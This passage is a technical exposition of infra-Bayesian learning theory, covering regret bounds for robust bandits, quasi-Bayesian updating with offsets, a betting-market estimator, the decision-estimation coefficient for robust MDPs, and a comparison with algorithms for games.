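These results mean that the number of parameters isn't enough to judge how hard learning will be, even when every hypothesis is an equality. An equality that depends on a very rare event is nearly as hard to learn as an inequality. Kosoy and Pathak's definition of linear robust bandits therefore admits only hypotheses whose S is above a chosen minimum.

### Faster rates

Regret can grow much more slowly than √T if playing the arm that a false hypothesis recommends reveals that the hypothesis is false. Kosoy's thesis defines a gap g to capture this condition. If a false hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one but recommends an arm that isn't best under the true one, the outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm must be at least g apart. No average outcome can fit both, so the learner detects the error after a limited number of plays.

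With a positive gap, the regret of IUCB is of order

(R²·(1/S²)·D_W^(5/3)·D_Z⁴ / g)·ln T + D_Z²·C,

again up to logarithms of the other quantities. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but ln T by only 1.5. The learner can use the same noise allowance η as before, so it doesn't need to know whether there is a gap.

The condition is strong. It holds, for example, if the best arm guarantees 0.7 and no other arm ever has an expected reward above 0.6. It fails in the triangle example, because all the lines pass through the centre. It also usually fails if arms and hypotheses both vary continuously, because a hypothesis very close to the truth tends to recommend a slightly wrong arm.

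Appel and Kosoy improved the general bound in 2025. For finite sets of actions and outcomes, they reduced the dependence on the number of parameters from D_Z² to D_Z, which matches the classical result for linear bandits. In the medical example, which has ten coordinates, this removes a factor of ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Instead of IUCB, they use an algorithm that weighs possible regret against information using the decision-estimation coefficient. The factors R and 1/S remain in its bound.

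No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require that rate. Neither IUCB nor the 2025 algorithm is guaranteed to run in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak have since given a polynomial-time algorithm for when the sets of arms and outcomes are both balls, and its regret also grows like √T up to logarithmic factors.

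## Weighing many incomplete hypotheses: priors, updating and betting

The algorithms for reward lower bounds and linear equations keep a hypothesis until the data refute it, then discard it. A Bayesian learner adjusts more gradually, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis assigned to what happened. An incomplete hypothesis gives a range of probabilities, so it has no single likelihood.

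Scoring each hypothesis by its best member fails because, as data accumulates, the learner increasingly favours the hypothesis that allows everything, from which it can learn nothing. That hypothesis always has a member that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, so its weight never falls. Suppose an arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and a rival hypothesis specifies exactly this probability. After seven rewards in ten rounds, the rival's weight has shrunk to 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1/450, of its initial value.

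Scoring by the worst member is too strict, because it can give a true hypothesis a score of zero. For example, the hypothesis "this arm pays with probability at least 0.7" allows a probability of 1, so its score falls to zero the first time the arm doesn't pay, even if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that allows everything also gets a score of zero, in the first round, though that may seem right.

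### A prior over incomplete hypotheses

A quasi-Bayesian agent avoids likelihoods at first by choosing a whole policy before the first round. It has a prior weight ζ(h) for each hypothesis h and gives a policy π the value

Σ_h ζ(h)·L_h(π),

where L_h(π) is the lower expectation of the total reward if the agent follows π and h is true. The agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis but takes an ordinary weighted average across hypotheses.

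Suppose there are two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Arm A guarantees | Arm B guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3, anything can happen | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For a single round, A is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 and B is worth 0.27. The third hypothesis adds nothing to either, so it can't affect the choice, even if its weight is 0.99. A disaster that may strike whatever the agent does lowers the value of all policies equally. This answers a common worry about worst-case reasoning, that an agent which can imagine unlimited disasters will be unable to choose.

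Over 1,000 rounds, always playing A is worth 480. A better policy starts with B and switches permanently to A if B's total reward ever falls more than 20 below 0.7 times the number of rounds played. Under hypothesis 1, this policy earns at least 679 in expectation, however B's rewards vary. Under hypothesis 2, B almost never falls that far behind, so the policy earns about 900. Its value is about 0.6 × 679 + 0.3 × 900 = 677. The agent experiments because policies that experiment have a higher value, so it needs no separate rule for exploration.

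If some learner has a worst-case regret of at most R under every hypothesis, then the quasi-Bayesian agent's regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most R/w. The agent maximizes the weighted sum of guaranteed rewards, so its weighted average of worst-case regrets is also at most R. None of these regrets can be negative, because nature can always hold the agent to the guaranteed value, so each regret multiplied by its weight is at most R. With R = 1,000 and w = 0.1, the bound is 10,000. The bound is useful only if the true hypothesis has a reasonable weight and the number of rounds is large compared with R/w.

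The difficulty is the number of policies. With two actions and two possible outcomes per round, a deterministic policy for 20 rounds must specify an action for each of about a million histories. An ordinary Bayesian can update after each round and plan only for the histories that remain possible. To do the same, a quasi-Bayesian agent needs an update rule that leads to the choices it would have planned in advance.

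### Updating without abandoning the plan

A small game shows the problem with the obvious update rule, which is to condition every distribution in the credal set separately. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the player receives $100. If not, the player bets on red or black and receives $100 for a correct guess.

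Before the draw, the plan "bet on black" wins with any black or yellow ball, so its probability of winning is 2/3 whatever the mix of the two colors. The plan "bet on red" wins with any red or yellow ball, so its probability of winning can be as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. The cautious player therefore plans to bet on black.

Now the player is told that the ball is not yellow. If the urn has k black balls, the probability of red is 30/(30 + k), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing. The player therefore switches to red, despite having already allowed for this announcement in the plan.

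The new worst case for black is an urn without black balls. But such an urn has 60 yellow ones, so the player would probably have won before having to bet. Conditioning each distribution separately discards this fact. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps it. For each distribution in the set, the agent records the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1. It also records an offset, the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur. For an urn with k black balls, the offset is $100 × (60 − k)/90. The two bets are then worth

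- black: 100·k/90 + 100·(60 − k)/90 = $67 for every k;
- red: 100·30/90 + 100·(60 − k)/90, which is $33 in the worst case.

These values are the same as before the draw, so the player keeps to the plan. This holds in general, because each sum is the original expected reward of a policy, split into two parts. Economists and decision theorists call this dynamic consistency.

If a yellow ball pays nothing, the offsets are zero. In the worst case, a bet on red is then worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so red is the right bet both before and after the announcement. The best choice after the same observation can therefore depend on the stakes in a branch that is no longer possible. For a player with a single distribution, the offset is the same for both bets and cancels out, which is why Bayes' rule can ignore it.

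The rule has a precedent in economics. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) studied how people with several priors, or with non-additive probabilities, might update. The economist Pires explains that the updated preferences under their rule depend on what the agent assumes it would have received if the observed event had not occurred. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured assuming the best possible prize. The agent then keeps only the priors that assigned the observed event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those.

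In the urn game, that leaves the urn with 60 black balls, where black has a probability of 2/3. The agent therefore bets on black whatever yellow pays. This matches the plan when yellow pays $100, the best prize, but when yellow pays nothing, the plan was to bet on red. Infra-Bayesianism avoids the conflict by using the reward that the agent's own policy would have earned in the other branches.

This also determines how the agent changes the weights of whole hypotheses. After an observation, the agent calculates a hypothesis's lower expectation twice, once as if every outcome still possible paid 1 and once as if every such outcome paid 0, leaving the rewards for ruled-out outcomes unchanged. It then multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the difference. In the urn game, with $100 as the unit of reward, the factor for "not yellow" is 1 if a yellow ball pays $100 and 1/3 if it pays nothing.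 These are the highest and lowest probabilities of "not yellow" that the hypothesis allows. Scoring a hypothesis by its best member is therefore correct when the ruled-out outcomes pay 1, and scoring it by its worst member is correct when they pay 0, but neither is correct in general.

The offsets make beliefs more complicated, since a credal set with offsets is usually not equivalent to any credal set without them. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, introduces objects beyond credal sets only in the last of its five parts. An agent that updates in this way also has to know its reward in branches that did not occur, so its beliefs, unlike an ordinary Bayesian's, depend on its goals.

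### Gamblers in place of likelihoods

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) adapted logical induction for a learner that only predicts. Logical induction is a method by Garrabrant and colleagues in which imaginary traders bet on mathematical statements. In Kosoy's version, the forecaster announces probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and gamblers bet against those probabilities. Each incomplete hypothesis has gamblers whose bets profit on average if that hypothesis is true.

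Such bets exist because the hypotheses are convex sets. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. For example, suppose a faulty sensor reports one of three values, and with probability 0.3 it picks the value uniformly at random. Each value then has a probability of at least 0.1, however the sensor behaves the rest of the time. If the forecaster gives one value a probability of 0.04, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that value comes up, and the ticket's expected payoff is at least 10 cents.

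The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit. The bets themselves depend on the probabilities, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist. Each gambler can then win only a limited amount. A gambler with a true hypothesis would keep winning if the forecasts stayed outside its set, so the forecasts have to approach the set.

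Kosoy's theorem covers any countable list of incomplete hypotheses. With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every true hypothesis on the list. Suppose every second bit in a sequence copies the one before it, and the other bits follow no pattern the forecaster could compute. If the copying rule is on the list, the forecast probability that a pair of bits will match tends to 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead. This holds even if the unpredictable bits depend on the forecasts.

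The convergence is weaker than what Bayesian learners achieve when an exact hypothesis is true. A Bayesian's forecasts eventually become reliable for the whole infinite future at once, whereas the designer of Kosoy's forecaster has to choose in advance how far ahead it must be reliable. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and the fixed-point argument does not provide an algorithm.

### The Robust Universal Estimator

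Appel and Kosoy turned the idea into an explicit algorithm for finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, with a bound on its errors. Their Robust Universal Estimator has one bettor for each hypothesis, and the bettor's share of total wealth is the hypothesis's weight. In each round, the algorithm computes a market price for every arm, and each price is a single probability distribution over outcomes. The learner then plays an arm, observes the outcome and settles the bets.

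Let p be the market price for the arm and q the closest distribution to p that the bettor's hypothesis allows. The algorithm measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = 1 − Σ_o √(p(o)·q(o)),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. When outcome o occurs, the algorithm multiplies the bettor's wealth by

√(q(o)/p(o)) + D².

If the hypothesis is "this arm pays with probability at least 0.7" and the market price is 0.5, the closest allowed probability is 0.7 and D² is about 0.021. If the arm pays, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by √(0.7/0.5) + 0.021 ≈ 1.204. If it doesn't, the factor is √(0.3/0.5) + 0.021 ≈ 0.796.

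If the market price is right, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If the hypothesis is true, the average factor is at least 0.7 × 1.204 + 0.3 × 0.796 ≈ 1.08. With 70 payments in 100 rounds and a price that stayed at 0.5, the bettor's wealth would grow about 470-fold. If the hypothesis is false and the arm pays only 50 times, the bettor has about 12% of its wealth left.

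At a market price of 0.8, the hypothesis allows p, so q equals p, the factor is 1 for either outcome, and the bettor in effect makes no bet. A bettor whose hypothesis allows everything never bets, so it always keeps its initial wealth but has no influence on the price. This removes the difficulty with likelihoods.

The algorithm sets the price so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Suppose there are two bettors, "at least 0.7" and "at most 0.4", each with wealth 0.5. The price that minimizes the wealth-weighted sum of their squared distances is about 0.552. If the arm pays, their wealth becomes 0.569 and 0.431, and if it doesn't, 0.415 and 0.585. Each price solves a convex minimization problem, so the learner can compute it without a fixed-point theorem.

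### Why the market needs a pessimist

These bettors make the prices accurate, but accuracy isn't enough when hypotheses are incomplete. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm whose true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7. The arm always gives 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor for "at least 0.7" has nothing to bet on. A learner that relies on the prediction will still overestimate the arm by 0.1 in every round, and may neglect another arm that always gives 0.85.

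The remedy is a pessimistic bettor, which starts with about half of the total wealth and bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Each round multiplies its wealth by

1 + ε·(predicted reward − actual reward),

where ε is √(ln 2 / T) for T rounds, or ½ if that is smaller. For 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.0083. If the market kept promising 0.9 while the arm paid 0.8, the pessimistic bettor would double its wealth in about 830 rounds and own everything. Since total wealth is constant and the other bettors never go completely broke, the predictions must come down before then. The estimator also has a third kind of bettor, with a tiny share of the wealth and a uniform prediction, to prevent division by zero.

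Appel and Kosoy prove a separate bound for each kind of error. With N hypotheses and probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between the prices and a true hypothesis add up to at most

ln(2N/δ)

over all rounds, however many there are. Each distance is an average over the arms the learner might have chosen in that round. Again with probability at least 1 − δ, the total overestimate of reward is at most

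√T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2·ln(1/δ))).

The first bound reflects the limit on wealth. A hypothesis's bettor starts with a share of 1/(2N), so its wealth can grow at most 2N-fold, and the factor 1/δ allows for bad luck. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12.2. The market could therefore price an arm at 0.5 in fewer than 580 rounds if the true hypothesis gives it a lower bound of 0.7. With a million hypotheses, the bound rises only to about 19. Appel and Kosoy note that the bound is close to the corresponding one for ordinary Bayesian updating, so making the hypotheses incomplete hardly reduces accuracy.

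The second bound, on the loss from guarding against hypotheses that overstate the reward, is about 470 after 10,000 rounds (0.047 per round) and about 4,700 after a million (0.0047 per round). It does not depend on the number of hypotheses.

For an infinite class, the learner first picks finitely many hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within a small distance ε of one of them. It then widens each chosen hypothesis to allow every distribution within ε of its credal set. If any hypothesis in the class is true, the widened version of its neighbour is also true, so the market can run on the finite list. For linear robust bandits with D_Z parameters, the resulting bound on the squared distances grows only like D_Z·ln T. Proofs for exact models need a different argument, because an exact hypothesis that is only close to the truth is false.

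The estimator predicts outcomes but does not choose arms. A separate rule has to turn its prices into actions.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built a small agent for problems without states, using the updating rule instead of the betting market. They presented it at a workshop in 2026 as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The agent allows only finitely many outcomes, stores its beliefs as a finite list of distributions with weights and offsets, and evaluates a policy by the worst entry on the list. The list doesn't grow because the update is linear and so adds no new corners to the set of beliefs.

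The first test checked the code by giving the agent a list with only one entry, which should make it behave like an ordinary Bayesian. In four two-armed bandits, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

In the second test, nature could vary each arm's probability of payment from round to round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always played arm 2, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents each put all their prior weight on one extreme case, and some of them therefore chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen arm 2. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the problem doesn't supply, but not that Bayesian agents do worse in general. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm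 1 had paid more in every round so far, because its only hypothesis doesn't guarantee that this will continue.

A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave $1 in an open one. Leaving the dollar is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent left it. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

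The most informative test involved a trap. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm gave rewards more often, but assigned no probabilities to whether the world was "safe" or "risky". One Bayesian agent was greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true. Regret in this test is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

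| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
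| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such choices. The agent quickly learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

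The wrong prior in this comparison was extreme. The figures imply that choosing the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, which corresponds to a 1% chance of catastrophe. A Bayesian who knows which arm pays more gains 0.4 by choosing it in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. For a single round, the gamble is worthwhile only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% or 10% would therefore start out just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, even though both priors are far from the true 99%.

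The agent combines "safe" and "risky" into one pessimistic belief, so it also doesn't show what a prior over many incomplete hypotheses can do. With a separate hypothesis for safe worlds, a quasi-Bayesian agent would weigh the possible gain in those worlds against the danger, and might try the better arm if the run were long enough. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds, and they leave large hypothesis classes and decisions with several steps to future work.

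## Reward guarantees in environments with states

In a bandit, a bad choice reduces the learner's reward for one round. In an environment with states, it can also leave the learner in a worse position for later rounds. A guarantee therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions, and there may be far more of them than the learner could try. Appel and Kosoy showed in 2025 that regret can still grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors, when there are finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses only hypotheses that are lower bounds on reward.

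### Episodes as rounds of a bandit

Suppose the learner's experience consists of T episodes, each with H steps. At every step, the learner observes which of S states it is in and takes one of A actions. It then receives a reward and moves to another state. After the last step, the environment starts afresh, so a mistake can spoil only one episode. (Learning without such restarts is harder.)

A robust Markov decision process h assigns a credal set h(i, s, a) to each step i, state s and action a. The set contains joint distributions over the reward and the next state. As in a robust bandit, nature sees the action and the whole history before it picks a distribution from the set.

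An episodic environment with states becomes a robust bandit if each episode counts as one round. The arms are policies, which give the probability of each action at each step and state. The outcome is a trajectory, the full list of states, actions and rewards in the episode. A policy's credal set contains every distribution over trajectories that nature can produce when the learner follows that policy.

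The guaranteed value comes from working backwards. After the last step nothing remains to earn, so V_{H+1}(s) = 0. For earlier steps,

V_i(s) = max over actions a of the minimum of E_P[r + V_{i+1}(s′)] over all P in h(i, s, a),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The value of the initial state is the benchmark for one episode. Appel and Kosoy scale the rewards so that this benchmark is at most 1.

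Treating each policy as a separate arm would be impractical. With 20 steps, two states and two actions, there are 2⁴⁰ deterministic policies, or about a trillion. The index rule for finitely many arms has a regret bound of about √(AT ln T) for A arms and T episodes, which would be useless until T was well above a trillion.

### Why lower bounds are enough

A robust process can contain any convex sets at all, so no finite list of numbers describes every possible one. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by replacing each process with a much simpler hypothesis, which they call a partial half-space model. For each step and state, it names one recommended action, a number f(s′) between 0 and 1 for each possible next state, and a constant c. It then makes a single claim about the recommended action:

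E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c.

The model places no restriction on the other actions.

As an example, consider a courier whose day has two steps. In the morning she takes the motorway or the coast road, and in the afternoon she delivers parcels or letters. The motorway is sometimes clear, in which case she arrives on time with probability 0.9. When it is congested, she arrives on time with probability 0.5 but receives a supplement of 0.1. Nature decides which it is. On the coast road she always has a probability of 0.6 of being on time. Her average pay in the afternoon is at least the following:

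| | Parcels | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The afternoon comes first in the calculation. If she is on time she should deliver parcels, which guarantee 0.8, and if she is late she should deliver letters, which guarantee 0.3. The morning choices are then worth

- clear motorway: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75;
- congested motorway: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65;
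- coast road: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

The motorway has the better worst case, so the guaranteed value of the day is 0.65.

The partial half-space model contains only three claims. In the morning, taking the motorway gives an expected total of at least 0.65, counting its pay plus 0.8 if she arrives on time or 0.3 if she arrives late. Parcels pay at least 0.8 on average when she is on time, and letters pay at least 0.3 on average when she is late.

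These claims are true whenever the full description is true, because 0.65 was the minimum expected reward over everything nature could do on the motorway. They also give the same guarantee as the full description. A courier who follows the recommendations gets an expected reward of at least 0.65, and no other plan has a higher guarantee, since the model allows the coast road to give no reward and always make her late.

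The same argument works for any number of steps, with f as the values at the next step and c as the value of the current state. If the simpler model has the right values at step i + 1, its recommended action is worth exactly c at step i. An unrecommended action might now give no reward and lead to the worst next state, but every action in the original process guaranteed at least that much, so the maximum is still c.

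The simpler model allows behaviour that the full process rules out. For example, the courier could be late every day and receive a supplement of 0.35, because 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. This makes no difference to a learner that only has to match the guarantee. If its regret is low whenever a partial half-space model is true, it is also low whenever any robust process with the same states and actions is true.

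A model can also leave a state unspecified by setting c to zero there. If the courier knows nothing about her pay when she is late, the congested motorway is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 and the coast road is worth 0.48. She should still take the motorway, but the guarantee falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

With five steps and ten states, a partial half-space model consists of 50 recommended actions and 550 numbers. That is a lot, but a learner can handle a class of such models statistically. A partial model also suits the problem better than a full model would, because its lower bounds are about what the player sees. Tian and colleagues point out that a player who never sees the opponent's actions can't learn how those actions affect the game, even from infinitely many episodes.

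### The decision-estimation coefficient

The market estimator supplies predictions for every arm, but the learner still has to choose one. It should favour arms with high predicted reward, but also try arms that would expose errors in the predictions. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well these two aims can be combined. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced it in 2021 for hypotheses that describe the environment exactly.

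One version of the ordinary coefficient depends on the learner's current predictions and a small tolerance ε. The learner chooses a probability p(a) for each arm. An opponent then picks the hypothesis that maximizes regret, among those whose squared Hellinger distance from the predictions, averaged over the learner's choice of arm, is at most ε². The coefficient is the regret per round when the learner chooses the best probabilities. If it is small, the learner can choose probabilities so that any hypothesis that would give it high regret would also produce data noticeably different from its predictions.

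Appel and Kosoy make two main changes for credal sets. First, they measure distance in one direction only, from the prediction to the nearest distribution that the hypothesis allows, as in the market's bets. Counting the other allowed distributions too would be misleading. For example, the hypothesis "at least 0.7" allows probabilities far from 0.8, but no data from an arm that gives a reward 80% of the time could contradict it.

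Second, the cutoff at ε² becomes gradual, which is why they call their version "fuzzy". The opponent may spread a total weight of at most 1 over several hypotheses, and only the weighted average of the squared distances has to stay below ε². A hypothesis at squared distance 4ε² no longer drops out, but counts with a weight of up to ¼. In symbols, the coefficient is

the minimum over p of the maximum over w of Σ_h w(h)·(V_h − predicted reward under p),

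where the weights w(h) must satisfy the limit on the average distance. The formula compares the guaranteed value V_h with the market's predicted reward, since h itself may say nothing about the reward of the arm that the learner plays.

Consider A arms that, according to the market, each pay half the time. The rival hypotheses each say that one particular arm pays with probability at least ½ + Δ, and nothing about the other arms. If the learner plays all arms equally often, it tries the arm in question in 1/A of the rounds. The squared distance there is at least Δ²/2, so the average over arms is at least Δ²/(2A). A hypothesis can stay within the tolerance only if

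Δ ≤ √(2A)·ε.

The coefficient for these predictions is therefore at most √(2A)·ε, or about 0.045 for ten arms and ε = 0.01. If some arms look better than others, the learner should play those more often, and the coefficient stays of the same order.

### From estimates to decisions

The Estimations-to-Decisions algorithm uses the coefficient. Let β = ln(2N/δ) be the limit on the market's total squared error, where N is the number of hypotheses and δ is the failure probability. Each round has four steps.

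1. Get the market's prediction for every arm.
2. Keep the hypotheses whose squared distances from past predictions add up to at most β.
3. Find the probabilities p that achieve the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for these hypotheses, with ε² = β/T.
4. Draw an arm from p, observe the outcome and update the market.

The proof of the regret bound shows why the gradual cutoff is useful. Let D² be the squared distance from the market's prediction to the true hypothesis in some round. If D² is at most ε², the benchmark exceeds the predicted reward by at most the coefficient. If D² is larger, the true hypothesis still counts with weight ε²/D², so the gap is at most D²/ε² times the coefficient. With a sharp cutoff, the gap would have no bound in such a round.

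In either case, the gap is at most (1 + D²/ε²) times the coefficient. The values of D² add up to at most β over all rounds, so the gaps add up to at most

(T + β/ε²)·coefficient = 2T·coefficient.

The learner's actual reward may also fall short of the prediction. The pessimistic bettor limits the total of these overestimates to some α, which grows like √T. Including the small chance that one of the market's own bounds fails, the result is

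regret ≤ 2T·coefficient + α + 2δT.

For the A-armed example, the first term is 2√(2AβT). With δ = 1/T, β grows only logarithmically, so the term has the same order as the regret of the index rule, although the constants are worse. But the more complicated method also works for problems with more structure.

### What the lower bound settles

Appel and Kosoy also prove that a large coefficient makes high regret unavoidable, but there is a gap between the two limits. The table shows how regret grows when the coefficient shrinks at different rates. It omits logarithms and the market's errors.

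| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper limit on regret | Lower limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^0.50 | theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^0.75 | T^0.50 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^0.83 | T^0.75 |

For exact hypotheses, the corresponding lower limit is much tighter. The robust theory therefore doesn't establish whether an algorithm with T^0.75 regret is close to the best possible.

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a multiple of T^q for some q less than 1. Estimations-to-Decisions does this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and an estimator with small enough errors exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, as 1/ln(1/ε) does, no algorithm can.

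This definition of learnable is fairly strict. An algorithm with a regret of T/ln T does not meet it, even though its average loss per round tends to zero. Such learning would be extremely slow, since halving the average loss would require squaring the number of rounds. The condition on the estimator also matters, because a class can be so large that even the predictions cannot be learned.

### Policies as arms

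To apply the method to an environment with states, Appel and Kosoy replace the ordinary Hellinger distance with one that compares, at each step of the episode, the predicted reward and next state with the credal set for the current state and action. It then adds up the squared distances and averages the sum over the trajectories that the market predicts.

With this distance, the coefficient is at most of order

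√(HSA)·ε.

This is the result for A arms with HSA in place of A, because a better reward can be hidden behind any of the HSA combinations of step, state and action in an episode, rather than behind any of A arms. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, because what the learner finds out by taking an action in a state applies to every policy that takes that action there.

To find a suitable policy, the proof works backwards through the steps, as in the courier's example, but it uses the market's predictions instead of worst cases and adds a bonus in each state. The bonus is larger for states that the policy rarely reaches, where an error would take longer to notice. The policy and the bonuses depend on each other, so the proof has to show that some policy is consistent with its own bonuses. One such policy is enough, whereas the corresponding method for exact models draws at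 random from several.

The market also needs a version for partial half-space models, because there are infinitely many of them. Its total squared error is of order HS², up to logarithms, which is roughly the number of numbers in a model. Substituting this for β gives a regret of order

T·√(HSA)·√(HS²/T) = H·√(S³AT),

again up to logarithms. The models that come out of the backward calculation use the same values f for every state at a given step, so they need only about HS numbers. The larger class allows different values for each state, which suggests that there is room to tighten the bound.

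### A comparison with algorithms for games

Appel and Kosoy compare their result with the one by Tian and colleagues, whose algorithm for games with unseen opponents was the best earlier method they knew of for this setting. It runs a separate adversarial-bandit algorithm for each step and state. After every action, that algorithm receives the reward plus an estimate of what the learner can still earn from the next state. When T is at least H³SA, the regret is of order

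H²·(SAT²)^(1/3).

Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total reward in an episode can reach H. Rescaling that total to at most 1 divides their bound by H, leaving H·(SAT²)^(1/3). Appel and Kosoy's bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S, so it becomes the smaller of the two only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million with ten states and four actions.

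The power ⅔ in the older bound comes from a trade-off in how long the learner keeps old data. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote about the same kind of game, illustrates it with a state at the second step where the learner has only one action. Over a million episodes, the loss in this state is 0 in the first 990,000 and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never rises above 0.01 in those last episodes, so the estimates that reach the first step add up to at most 100, while the true losses add up to 10,000. Forgetting old data sooner reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the learner relies on about W recent episodes out of T, the lag adds about W to the regret and the noise adds about T/√W. These are equal when W is T^(2/3), and each is then T^(2/3).

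Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict by judging whole sets of estimates together. Their algorithm assigns weights to candidate tables, each of which predicts the remaining loss from every state. A table loses weight when its predictions for successive steps don't fit the observed losses. For the correct table and the safest policy, the expected immediate loss plus the predicted loss from the next state is at most the predicted loss from the current state, whatever the opponent does. With rewards in place of losses, a partial half-space model contains the same kind of inequality. The two algorithms are rather different, but both reach √T bounds using one-sided statements about the value of states.

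Their regret bound is H^(3/2)·S·√(AT), where S counts the states across all steps and the loss is at most 1 per step. The next table converts all three bounds to the same setting, with five steps, four actions, ten states per step, and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. It ignores constants and logarithms, so only the trends are reliable.

| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy | Liu and colleagues |
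|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The entries bound the average regret per episode, but the benchmarks for regret differ. In a robust process, nature sees the learner's action before responding, whereas in the games that Tian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues study, both players move at the same time. If the learner earns 1 by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails, tossing a coin guarantees an average reward of ½ when both move at once, but 0 when nature sees the learner's choice first. Liu and colleagues therefore note that the theorem by Appel and Kosoy doesn't apply to their games.

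Applying the algorithms for games to robust processes works better than the reverse. An opponent that reacts to the learner's action is equivalent to one that decides in advance how it would react to each action. Treating the opponent this way gives it many more possible moves, but neither of the bounds for games depends on that number. Both algorithms should therefore also work in a robust process with finitely many such moves, as long as nature's choices within an episode depend only on the current step, state and action. This condition is stricter than Appel and Kosoy's, which lets nature use the whole history of the episode.

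*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher benchmark when the opponent doesn't do its worst. The benchmark is the value the game would have if the opponent could choose, in each state, only among the strategies it used there in some episode. If an opponent could hold the learner to 0.2 but only plays strategies against which the learner can secure 0.6, the benchmark is 0.6. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark is the reward from the best response to that policy. The √T bound in the table also holds for this stronger benchmark. Similarly, in robust processes, a hypothesis with a higher guarantee can be true if nature uses only some of its options.

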